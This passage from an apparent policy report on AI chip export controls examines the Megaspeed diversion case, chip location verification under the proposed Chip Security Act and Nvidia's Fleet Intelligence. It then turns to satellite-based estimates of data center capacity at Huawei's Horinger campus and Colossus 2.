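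BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, more than two years after the first visit and after a scandal had drawn attention to the case. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted earlier that month to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies that she does. The article also reports that senators and the Treasury secretary then asked why the Commerce Department had not acted, and that Nvidia formed a committee to oversee its compliance with export controls.

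The listing covers Megaspeed and six other companies, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore unit of Alibaba. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, as quoted in Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. BIS did not find that any of the companies had diverted chips. The joint statement a week earlier announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Alibaba says Apex never diverted any advanced chips. Megaspeed says that it obeys US export controls and that Huang left in August 2025.

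Suppliers now need a license to sell controlled goods to Megaspeed, and BIS will probably deny it. McGuire argued that the listing would do little because it lacks a footnote that extends such bans to foreign-made products such as Nvidia's chips. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS rejected this reading. BIS seems to be right about advanced chips, since a separate rule already covers them wherever they are made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* concludes that the missing footnote could still let Megaspeed buy some weaker foreign-made chips and networking equipment.

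None of this helps to find the chips Megaspeed already has, and it may make them harder to count, because hardware that has to leave one building will move to another or to a warehouse. Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise data centers not to provide space or services to the listed companies, and Megaspeed's largest landlord had already dropped the company.

On November 12, Megaspeed promised a "comprehensive census" of its chips. It has hired an American law firm to lead the count and verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could answer most of the open questions if the lawyers get their list of serial numbers from Nvidia and the server makers. If Megaspeed supplies the list, the lawyers can confirm only that the company has the chips it says it has.

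Reuters reviewed 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. One records a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems involving Apex. The documents detail suppliers, deposits and loans, but they do not name the end users or show any hardware reaching China. The total is nearly three times the value of the recorded imports, but it also includes loans and data center agreements, so the difference does not measure missing chips.

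### The servers in Shanghai

The best evidence that Blackwell chips reached a site linked to Megaspeed's founder comes from a bank's loan filings. Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) and offered as collateral an Nvidia GB300 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell chips. Bloomberg reporters entered the rack's serial number from the filings in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had made the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

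Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer. It later said it had traced the serial numbers to its shipments to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025 and did not know how the equipment got to Shanghai, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*. The same machine therefore appears at the start and the end of the route in two documents from companies with no obvious reason to coordinate.

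Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the rack to the Shanghai site. Megaspeed was importing GB300s into Malaysia at about that time, but so were other companies. Megaspeed does have links to the site. Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, and in 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a picture of the Shanghai project as its own largest data center. Even if Megaspeed did send the rack, its 72 chips would be a tiny part of the 50,000.

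Some hardware in the filings is harder to interpret. Another company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, reported a server with Blackwell chips and 32 servers with H200s, but gave no serial numbers for the H200 servers, which makes them harder for outsiders to trace. A third, Shanghai Longjie, pledged Supermicro and Dell servers with Hopper chips, and it is unclear whether these had US approval. Since January 2026, finding an H200 in China has not been enough to prove smuggling, because BIS has licensed hundreds of thousands of them. BIS has no similar licensing policy for Blackwells.

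Kezhan also appears in shipping data. In May 2025 it received $11 million of goods by air from Malaysia. The customs document listed them as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers and the price of about $264,000 each fits an AI server. The document alone is good evidence that the description was false.

Loan filings are useful because the borrower wants the lender to believe that the equipment is real, and tax records are useful for the same reason. A smuggler who lies to customs about a server may later describe it accurately to a bank or tax office. Bloomberg used Chinese invoices to find about 300 servers with restricted Nvidia chips that Sharetronic sold to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. But this evidence covers only equipment that someone borrowed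 against or invoiced.

Nvidia has continued to play down the scale of diversion. In October 2026 it told Tom's Hardware that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent", as quoted by The Vanguard USA. That figure excludes any diversion that prosecutors have not found.

### How long the evidence stays good

A visit shows what was in one building on one day. The Malaysian site passed such a check in September 2024, and the official worried about what would happen next. Installed racks are harder to move than sealed boxes, so finding the chips running gives somewhat longer assurance, perhaps weeks or months. But the chips can still be moved, and BIS can't return often because its 1,840 checks a year cover every kind of controlled export.

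An inventory covers all the chips instead of one room, and it doesn't require inspecting each one. An inspector can pick serial numbers at random from the seller's list and ask to see those chips. If a share *f* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that all *n* chosen chips are present is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 50,000 missing out of 136,000, *f* is 0.37, and a sample of ten would include at least one missing chip 99 times in 100. If only 1 percent were missing, the inspector would need to ask for about 300 chips to have a 95 percent chance of noticing.

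This works only if the list is complete and the site managers don't know the numbers in advance. Nvidia's list for Megaspeed was apparently 50,000 chips short, so a sample drawn from it could not have included those chips. The inspector also has to reach all the sites at nearly the same time, or someone could move machines from one to another. A missing chip may be in China, in a warehouse or in a repair shop, so the inspector can use the result to decide what to ask about next. The inventory starts to go out of date as soon as anyone sells or moves a chip.

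A paper trail lasts much longer. Gigabyte's shipping record from 2025 will still show in 2030 that the rack went to Malaysia. But a document only records what someone wrote at a particular time, so the Shanghai filing does not show that the rack is still there. The filing also took about a year to come to light, and customers not named in the loan documents could have used the chips throughout that time. Chips that regularly reported their own location could shorten that delay.

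## Location checks built into chips

Bloomberg's reporters found the Blackwell rack in Shanghai only because a company had pledged it to a bank. If the rack's chips had had regular location checks in Malaysia, the checks would have started to fail soon after someone moved it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a safeguard of this kind for advanced AI chips sent abroad but doesn't specify which one.

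### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would require advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export, such as software that periodically checks in with a server. It would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

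The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the central clauses and notes that the earlier version had shorter deadlines. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip has been illegally diverted, but only as far as the techniques available at the time make practicable. It can be software, firmware (low-level software stored on a device), hardware, or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department could therefore comply without requiring any electronic location checks.

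The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, has said that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account, which first appeared in MIT Technology Review. Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

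By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reported that on December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to add it to the annual defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a bill on chipmaking equipment. The three bills had changed little in the negotiations. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

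### How reply time limits distance

The electronic check that researchers favor measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called this the most promising approach. It has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number. The server signs the message so that the chip can tell it is genuine.
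2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.
4. The server works out from its own clock how long the exchange took.

Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum but only about 200 in optical fiber, because glass slows it down. If the whole exchange takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has at most *t*/2 milliseconds to travel in each direction. So:

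Maximum distance = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100 × *t* kilometers

Suppose the chips are in a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the landmark is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and Shenzhen is about 2,600. Over fiber, a round trip from Singapore to Hainan would take at least 20 milliseconds, and one to Shenzhen at least 26.

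| Reply time to Singapore | Farthest the chip can be | Could it be in China? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | No |
| 22 milliseconds | 2,200 km | Yes, in Hainan |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Yes, in Hainan or Shenzhen |

A smuggler in Shenzhen can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. The chip can't prepare its answer in advance because it first needs the random number in the challenge. A relay in Johor would receive the challenge almost at once but would not help, because it would have to forward the challenge to Shenzhen for the signature and wait for the answer.

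A fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply proves very little, since the chip could be far away or on a bad connection. Landmarks therefore have to be close to where the chips are supposed to be. A server in Hong Kong would be little use for catching chips in Shenzhen, because a smuggler could delay every reply.

Slow connections are common enough to matter. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives an example from ordinary cloud servers, measured from British Columbia in September 2024. Amazon's nearest data centers replied several times faster than Microsoft's. The distance limit for Microsoft's servers reached across the Pacific, even though they were in places such as Washington state and California. The essay doubles the limit by multiplying signal speed by the full round-trip time, but half that distance is still thousands of kilometers.

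A cautious monitor would also allow for connections faster than fiber. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply from Hainan could in principle reach Singapore in about 13 milliseconds. A data center in Johor should be able to reply well within that time if the chip signs quickly. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign adds 100 kilometers to the limit.

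### Satellite positioning and reporting software

Satellite positioning is much more precise than measuring reply times, but it works poorly in data centers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the signals are weak and seldom get through the walls and roof of a large building, and that every server would need a receiver and an antenna. Satellite signals are also easier to fake than reply times, because anyone with a transmitter can imitate a satellite, but no one can make a reply travel faster than light.

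Software that reports an internet address is even cheaper, but easier to fool. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300s at addresses registered in China, with monitoring software that anyone on the internet could reach. But Lava warned, as The Vanguard USA reported, that a proxy or tunnel could route traffic through China while the hardware was somewhere else. A smuggler in Shenzhen can use the same method to appear to have a Malaysian address. Reply times would expose this, because the detour adds a delay.

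Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another idea, in which neighboring systems confirm that they are still together. This could reveal that someone had taken a few servers out of a data center, but it would help less if a smuggler moved the whole group.

### What the check depends on

The most serious weakness is the secret key. If a smuggler could copy it out of a chip, an ordinary computer in Johor could answer every challenge in two milliseconds while the chip itself ran in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access to a chip may be able to copy its key. They propose identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of GPUs in small tests, but an exporter would need it to work on hundreds of thousands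 of chips, including some held by people trying to defeat it.

Even an imperfect key would make smuggling more expensive. A smuggler with a rack of 72 chips would presumably have to extract 72 keys and might damage some of the chips.

The chip also has to be switched on and connected to the internet. A server stored in a warehouse can't respond to a location check, and neither can one in a data center that its owner keeps offline for security. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, points out that on-site audits could cover these data centers.

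Location checks would have helped in the Megaspeed case, but they would not have settled it. The missing Blackwells may have been in storage, and neither a boxed server nor a smuggled one would respond to a check. But investigators would have had a list of the chips that weren't responding, and storage would have become a less plausible explanation each month.

Chips already sold are a further problem. The IAPS report concluded that a software-only version was feasible, so manufacturers would not always have to redesign the hardware. According to IAPS, it could cost less than $1 million. But the owner has to install the software, and someone who has smuggled an H100 into China has no reason to. For the millions of chips already abroad, the checks would therefore mostly show which owners were willing to take part.

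*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared reply-time checks with video inspections, inventory software and other methods. It judged a central reply-time system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, the most robust and feasible choice. CSET expects the cost to be manageable but "non-trivial", and says the shortcomings have received too little attention. It argues mainly that the system would generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, a more modest claim than that it would prevent diversion.

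CSET also recommends making one organization responsible for keeping a record of where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales. Without that record, a server in Singapore might confirm that a chip was nearby, but nobody would know whether it was supposed to be there. BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party could keep the record, but CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

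### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built a location feature and demonstrated it privately. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, customers could choose to install the feature, which would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips, which have stronger security features than older models.

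The software is now part of Fleet Intelligence, a product Nvidia offers free to owners and operators of its data center chips. An operator installs a small program, or agent, on each server to report temperature, power use, faults and how busy the chips are. The agent is read-only, so it can't change the server's settings, and its source code is public.

Fleet Intelligence also checks that the chips are genuine. According to Nvidia's product description, the agent collects measurements from the GPU, signed using a certificate on the chip, and sends them to an Nvidia service. That service compares them with the expected values, daily or on demand. An inspector could rely on this check much more than on a photograph, and the dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case would fail it. But the check works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can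 monitor H100s and H200s, which made up most of the chips smuggled in 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate, but it can't verify them this way.

It is less clear how the product establishes location, since the product description gives no method. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, new machines start with no assigned location, and the operator sorts them into "compute zones" such as a data center, state or country. The location in an audit report is real evidence if it comes from reply times to Nvidia's servers, but only the operator's word if it comes from that label. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia told Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but the company would not say whether it would work against smuggling.

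An operator can also withdraw a server from the system with one command, which removes the server's credentials. According to Nvidia's documentation, the agent then sends no more data until someone enrolls it again. This is reasonable in a maintenance tool, since operators often retire and repair machines. For export control, someone has to notice that the data has stopped and follow up.

In November 2026 Nvidia began to require enrollment from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. At that point Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software. On November 30 it announced a broader rule requiring all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United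 States to use Fleet Intelligence so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits.

Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia had sold about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips by October 2025, so this is only 1 or 2 percent of them. The new rule will raise that share, but it is aimed at neoclouds. A shell company that buys a few servers from a reseller is unlikely to enroll them.

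There is little public test data on how well any of this works. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a demonstration on an H100, which suggests that the check need not be limited to the newest chips. Nvidia's product description and user guide give no error rates or typical distances. The 100,000 GPUs show that many operators can run the agent, but not how often it would place a chip in the wrong country. The physics of the method is sound, and Nvidia's own rule makes it hard to call the method infeasible, but its performance against smugglers can still fairly be called untested.

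### The dispute over backdoors

Before Nvidia had released any tracking software, Chinese officials were accusing it of tracking its chips. In the summer of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over the H20. The regulator said unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology", in the words of a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025).

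A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security, and a kill switch lets someone disable the device remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had either and argued that they never should, because hackers could find the same way in. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," it said, as quoted by Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

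That is a strong argument against secret access, but a reply-time check doesn't need any. The chip signs a number from the server and sends it back, which gives the server no control over the chip. The owner can know about the check and inspect its code.

The risk of ordinary software flaws is harder to dismiss. The Vanguard USA reported that Lava had found a serious flaw in DCGM Exporter, another Nvidia monitoring tool, that let attackers crash the monitoring without logging in. Nvidia has fixed the flaw. The tool's exposed endpoints also revealed the exact models and identification numbers of thousands of chips. A location agent would need better protection than those endpoints had, especially if the law required companies to run it.

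Supporters of the bill say it rules out the features Nvidia objects to, but it doesn't forbid a company to install a kill switch or a later Congress to require one. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, and quotes a clause as proof. Under that clause, nobody may read the law as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a device from working outside a permitted area). The clause therefore only prevents the government from using this law to demand a kill switch.

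According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced processor. Each processor would verify its license before connecting. A chip whose license had lapsed might then stop being useful, which is close to what the Chinese regulator said it was worried about.

Foreign buyers therefore have some reason for concern, even if the present bill covers only chip location. A company in Malaysia or the Gulf may not want its hardware sending regular reports to an American firm, whatever they contain. But it is unclear how many would buy other chips, since Huawei produces only a small fraction as much computing power as Nvidia. Nvidia also came under suspicion in 2025 even though it had avoided location software.

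### A location without a user

A passed location check doesn't show who is using the chip. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press in May 2025, pointed out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The chip's reply time would be the same in either case.

Fleet Intelligence would not fill the gap, because its agent collects data about machines, not customer accounts. A separate bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

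## Huawei's Horinger data center: finding and sizing a site from satellite images

A location check works only while a chip is running and online, but a satellite can photograph a data center without its owner's help. Commercial satellite images are now sharp enough to show the fans on a roof. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the fans remove. An analyst can therefore count and measure the fans to estimate how much power the computers inside can use, and from that how many chips there are.

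Epoch AI used satellite images to find and size a campus that Huawei is building in Horinger, Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that three of its AI buildings were running by August 2026, with a computing capacity of 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts their IT power at 170 megawatts (MW). IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead.

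### From cleared land to turning fans

Huawei itself had announced the campus, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, so Epoch AI did not have to discover it. The site has three zones, West, South and North, on land where villages used to stand. Buildings 1 and 2 are in the West zone, and Buildings 4, 5 and 6 are in the South.

| Image | Main features | Estimated capacity in operation |
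|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2023 | Land clearing in all three zones | None |
| February 24, 2025 | Building 1 complete from the outside; Building 4 complete except for several cooling towers; shells of Buildings 2 and 5 | None |
| June 8 and 11, 2025 | Fans turning at Building 1; Building 5 still without cooling or backup generators | 42 MW, 19,000 H100e |
| March 5, 2026 | Water vapor above Building 1; new cooling towers on Building 4, but no vapor and a crane overhead | Unchanged |
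| May 12, 2026 | Fans turning at Building 4, and cars parked in front | 87 MW, 41,000 H100e |
| June 7, 2026 | Building 2 complete, with construction equipment still around it | Unchanged |
| August 18, 2026 | Fans turning at Building 5; Building 6 under construction | 170 MW, 81,000 H100e |

Turning fans are the best evidence that a building is running. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan appears with colored fringes around it. Water vapor is also a good sign, because these towers cool by evaporation. The vapor is easiest to see in cold air, so its absence in summer is only weak evidence that a tower is off.

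Parked cars are much weaker evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that vehicles only suggest that staff are on site.

Building 2 looked finished in June but showed no sign of activity. According to a local government notice, its completion paperwork went through around September 23. Epoch AI allows three more months for installing servers and expects the building to start operating in December, which would bring the campus to 216 MW and 104,000 H100e.

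The North zone has nearly identical three-story buildings, but Cottier and Bye left them out. One roof has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the one next to it has no visible cooling equipment. AI servers can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers, so buildings with this little cooling probably contain ordinary computers. Someone who judged the campus by its floor area would have counted them as AI data centers.

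### From fans to computing capacity

The estimate is a chain of four calculations:

Heat removed = heat removed per cooling unit × number of units

IT power = heat removed ÷ cooling overhead

Chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the servers and network)

Computing capacity = chips × H100e per chip

For the first step, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses the type of equipment, the number and width of its fans, and the floor space it occupies to estimate how much heat it can remove. For example, one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates that these towers can remove 210.5 MW of heat.

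Some of that heat comes from lights and power supplies, so the second step divides the total heat by an overhead factor. This factor is more than 1 but less than the ratio of the whole site's peak power to its IT power, which Epoch AI assumes is 1.2 for Google. The Omaha building's IT power would then be between 175 and 210 MW.

At Horinger, the first two steps give 286 MW for Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5. Epoch AI assumes that only 76 percent of the racks contain equipment, which reduces this to about 217 MW. Leaving out Building 2, which is not running yet, gives the 170 MW.

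Cottier and Bye convert the 170 MW of IT power into about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment. They rate a 910C at 0.76 H100e and put the total at 81,000 H100e, which works out to 2.1 kW of IT power per H100e.

The result would be very different with Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a site in Memphis, Tennessee, with Nvidia B200s and B300s, where 946 MW supports 1.112 million H100e, or 0.85 kW per H100e. The table shows what the three Horinger buildings would hold at that rate.

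| | Ascend chips | Nvidia B200s or B300s |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 170 MW |
| IT power per H100e | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW |
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100e | 200,000 H100e |
| Number of chips | 113,000 | 80,000 |

The roofs would look the same in both cases.

### Chip type and occupancy

Epoch AI assumed that chips go into service four months after sale, so it inferred each building's chip types from its estimates of what Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. This method gave a mix of 910Cs and 910Bs for Building 1 and only 910Cs for the others. According to Huawei's documents, the campus also has "hypernode" servers, which the company designed mainly for training and running large models.

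This inference is sensible for a data center that belongs to a chipmaker. The quantity is also plausible, since the site would have used about 11 percent of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. The same inference would be much weaker for a company that buys chips from several suppliers or smuggles them.

Even when the chip model is identified correctly, the power per chip is an estimate. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another site in Inner Mongolia, with 221 MW and 123,000 H100e. Epoch AI thinks this site also uses 910Cs, but the figures work out to only 1.8 kW per H100e.

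The estimate depends heavily on the 76 percent occupancy figure, which comes from a report on the whole Horinger New Area. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports that the area has 62 data center projects at various stages, including sites for China Mobile and two large banks. Huawei's racks could be much fuller or emptier than the average. The three buildings would have 224 MW and about 107,000 H100e if all the racks were full, and 112 MW and about 53,000 H100e if half were.

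The chips in a full rack may also be idle. ABC Color cites a Tencent estimate that Chinese computing centers use less than 30 percent of their GPU capacity on average. The 81,000 H100e figure is installed capacity, and the chips could be doing far less work. It is also based on peak performance. If a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, as researchers at DeepSeek found, the 105,000 910Cs would be equivalent to about 63,000 H100s.

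As a rough check, local officials say the New Area has 146,000 petaflops of computing power for AI, where a petaflop is a million billion operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's three buildings have 160,000 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, which would be about 80,000 with 16-bit numbers. The two figures are compatible if the officials counted 16-bit operations, since the buildings would then have a little over half of the area's total. If the officials counted 8-bit operations, Epoch AI's estimate is too high, because it exceeds the total for the whole area.

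Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The upper bound is almost four times the lower bound, and that width seems about right given how many steps depend on outside information.

Forecasts for the site depend even more on which chip Huawei installs. Epoch AI expects Building 6 to open in early 2028 with 135 MW, which would add 64,000 H100e at 2.1 kW per H100e. But Huawei reportedly plans to fill the building with Ascend 950 chips, which Epoch AI rates at about half an H100 each. Assuming room for 100,000 of these chips and the usual 76 percent occupancy, Epoch AI estimates only 37,000 H100e, which is less than its estimate for the 83 MW Building 5.

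### How far off the cooling estimate can be

In the two cases where Epoch AI could find the true cooling capacity, its model was almost exactly right. One was the Omaha building, where a permit lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute through the cooling towers. By the industry's standard conversion, that flow removes about 212 MW of heat, which is within 1 percent of the model's result.

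For other sites, Epoch AI compared the model's estimates with less direct figures, such as the power needed for a known number of chips. The estimates were 77 to 118 percent of those figures. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit some of the same data, so its estimates for new sites may be less accurate. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be half or twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI says that 80 percent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

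A factor of 1.4 in either direction would put the power of the four Horinger buildings between about 200 and 400 MW. Xataka reports that Epoch AI also estimated the site's power at 304 MW from its electrical substation and 230 MW from its backup generators. Both estimates are within that range, and their average, 267 MW, is close to the 286 MW estimated from cooling. Backup generators don't always cover a site's full load, which may explain why their figure is lower.

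The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model then estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size, so they noticed the mistake. The same mistake at a smaller site might have produced a believable number.

### Colossus 2 and the company's own figures

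SpaceX owns Colossus 2 and described it in an S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. The filing lists a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power", a second of 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more with over 400 MW. Epoch AI assumes these figures cover only the servers that hold the chips, so it adds 14 percent for other IT equipment, for a total of 946 MW across the three phases.

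The images show when each phase was ready. In September 2025 the site had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW, but the gas turbines that would power it were not yet fully connected. They appeared to be by October 19, and Epoch AI dates the first cluster to that day's image. By June 2026 Epoch AI could see enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough turbines for about 900 MW, which are 10 and 5 percent below the figure from the filing.

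The figures agree well, and this time the number and type of chips come from a legal document rather than a guess about sales. The estimate of 1.112 million H100e for Colossus 2 is therefore much firmer than the one for Horinger. On these figures, Horinger has 18 percent as much IT power as Colossus 2 but only 7 percent as much computing capacity, because its chips use two and a half times as much electricity for the same work.

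What companies say about their data centers is not always reliable. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, but Epoch AI published an image in which it found cooling for only about 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI's current timeline lists only the first cluster, with 239 MW, as running at that point.

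### Checking announcements against images

The Federation of American Scientists study found a similar gap between a press release and a building site in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, a data center company, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman. A free European satellite image from the day before, at ten meters per pixel, confirms this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed soil inside it.

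On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows workers had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It had promised to open the site by September 2025, and later moved the first phase to December 2026.

The study's other case is Colossus 1, xAI's older Memphis site, where three substations are visible. The city's utility had given a capacity of 150 MW for one of them. The study's estimate for another, based on its similar size, was also about 150 MW, which matched the utility's later announcement. Estimates from cooling equipment were far less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

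Overhead images also revealed a breach of the rules at Colossus 1. Local authorities had offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

The study's author, a trained imagery analyst, had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not an entirely independent review. The author is still fairly blunt about the limits, arguing that ordinary satellite images are much better for following construction than for watching a finished site, where little changes on the outside. The images are also poorly suited to finding data centers that nobody has mentioned. Clouds can block the view, and a recent sharp image costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. But an image taken before the roof goes on may show details that later images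 can't, such as foundations that indicate how many rows of racks the builder has planned.

### Finding sites and counting them

Epoch AI usually starts by looking for possible data centers in news stories, company announcements, commercial databases and social media. It then searches free, low-resolution images of the area for newly cleared land, and buys sharper images to look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. A warehouse of the same size will usually have loading docks and trucks instead. In China, the substation is often inside a building, which makes it harder to see.

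A newspaper report that Amazon was building in Mississippi led Epoch AI to Madison County, where it found a large cleared area with buildings that matched those at an Amazon data center it already knew in Indiana. Sometimes it finds a site by accident. While looking for part of a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, its staff came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, the 13 American sites in it had about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the share at 44 percent, across 86 sites, for September 2026. By December 3 the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because the world total comes from chip sales estimates, which are also uncertain.

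The missing half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Most of the sites it lists are American, and it says that data centers below 100 MW are harder to find. *Largest AI Data Center*, a June 2026 analysis from Epoch AI, concludes that there are unlikely to be many sites larger than those Epoch AI has identified. This conclusion rests on a judgment about how thorough the search was, and it is more convincing for the United States, where permits are public, than for China.

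Outsiders know much less about China's data centers as a whole. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. The authors' firm, SemiAnalysis, tracked more than 1,000 facilities building by building and estimated a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, which includes ordinary data centers as well as AI ones. Horinger's four AI buildings account for about 1 percent of that total.

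Finding a building also doesn't identify the company that uses it. Epoch AI lists ByteDance only as "possibly" the owner and user of the chips at the VNET site. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to have a diverse set of users, but satellite images don't show who they are.

### Infrared images

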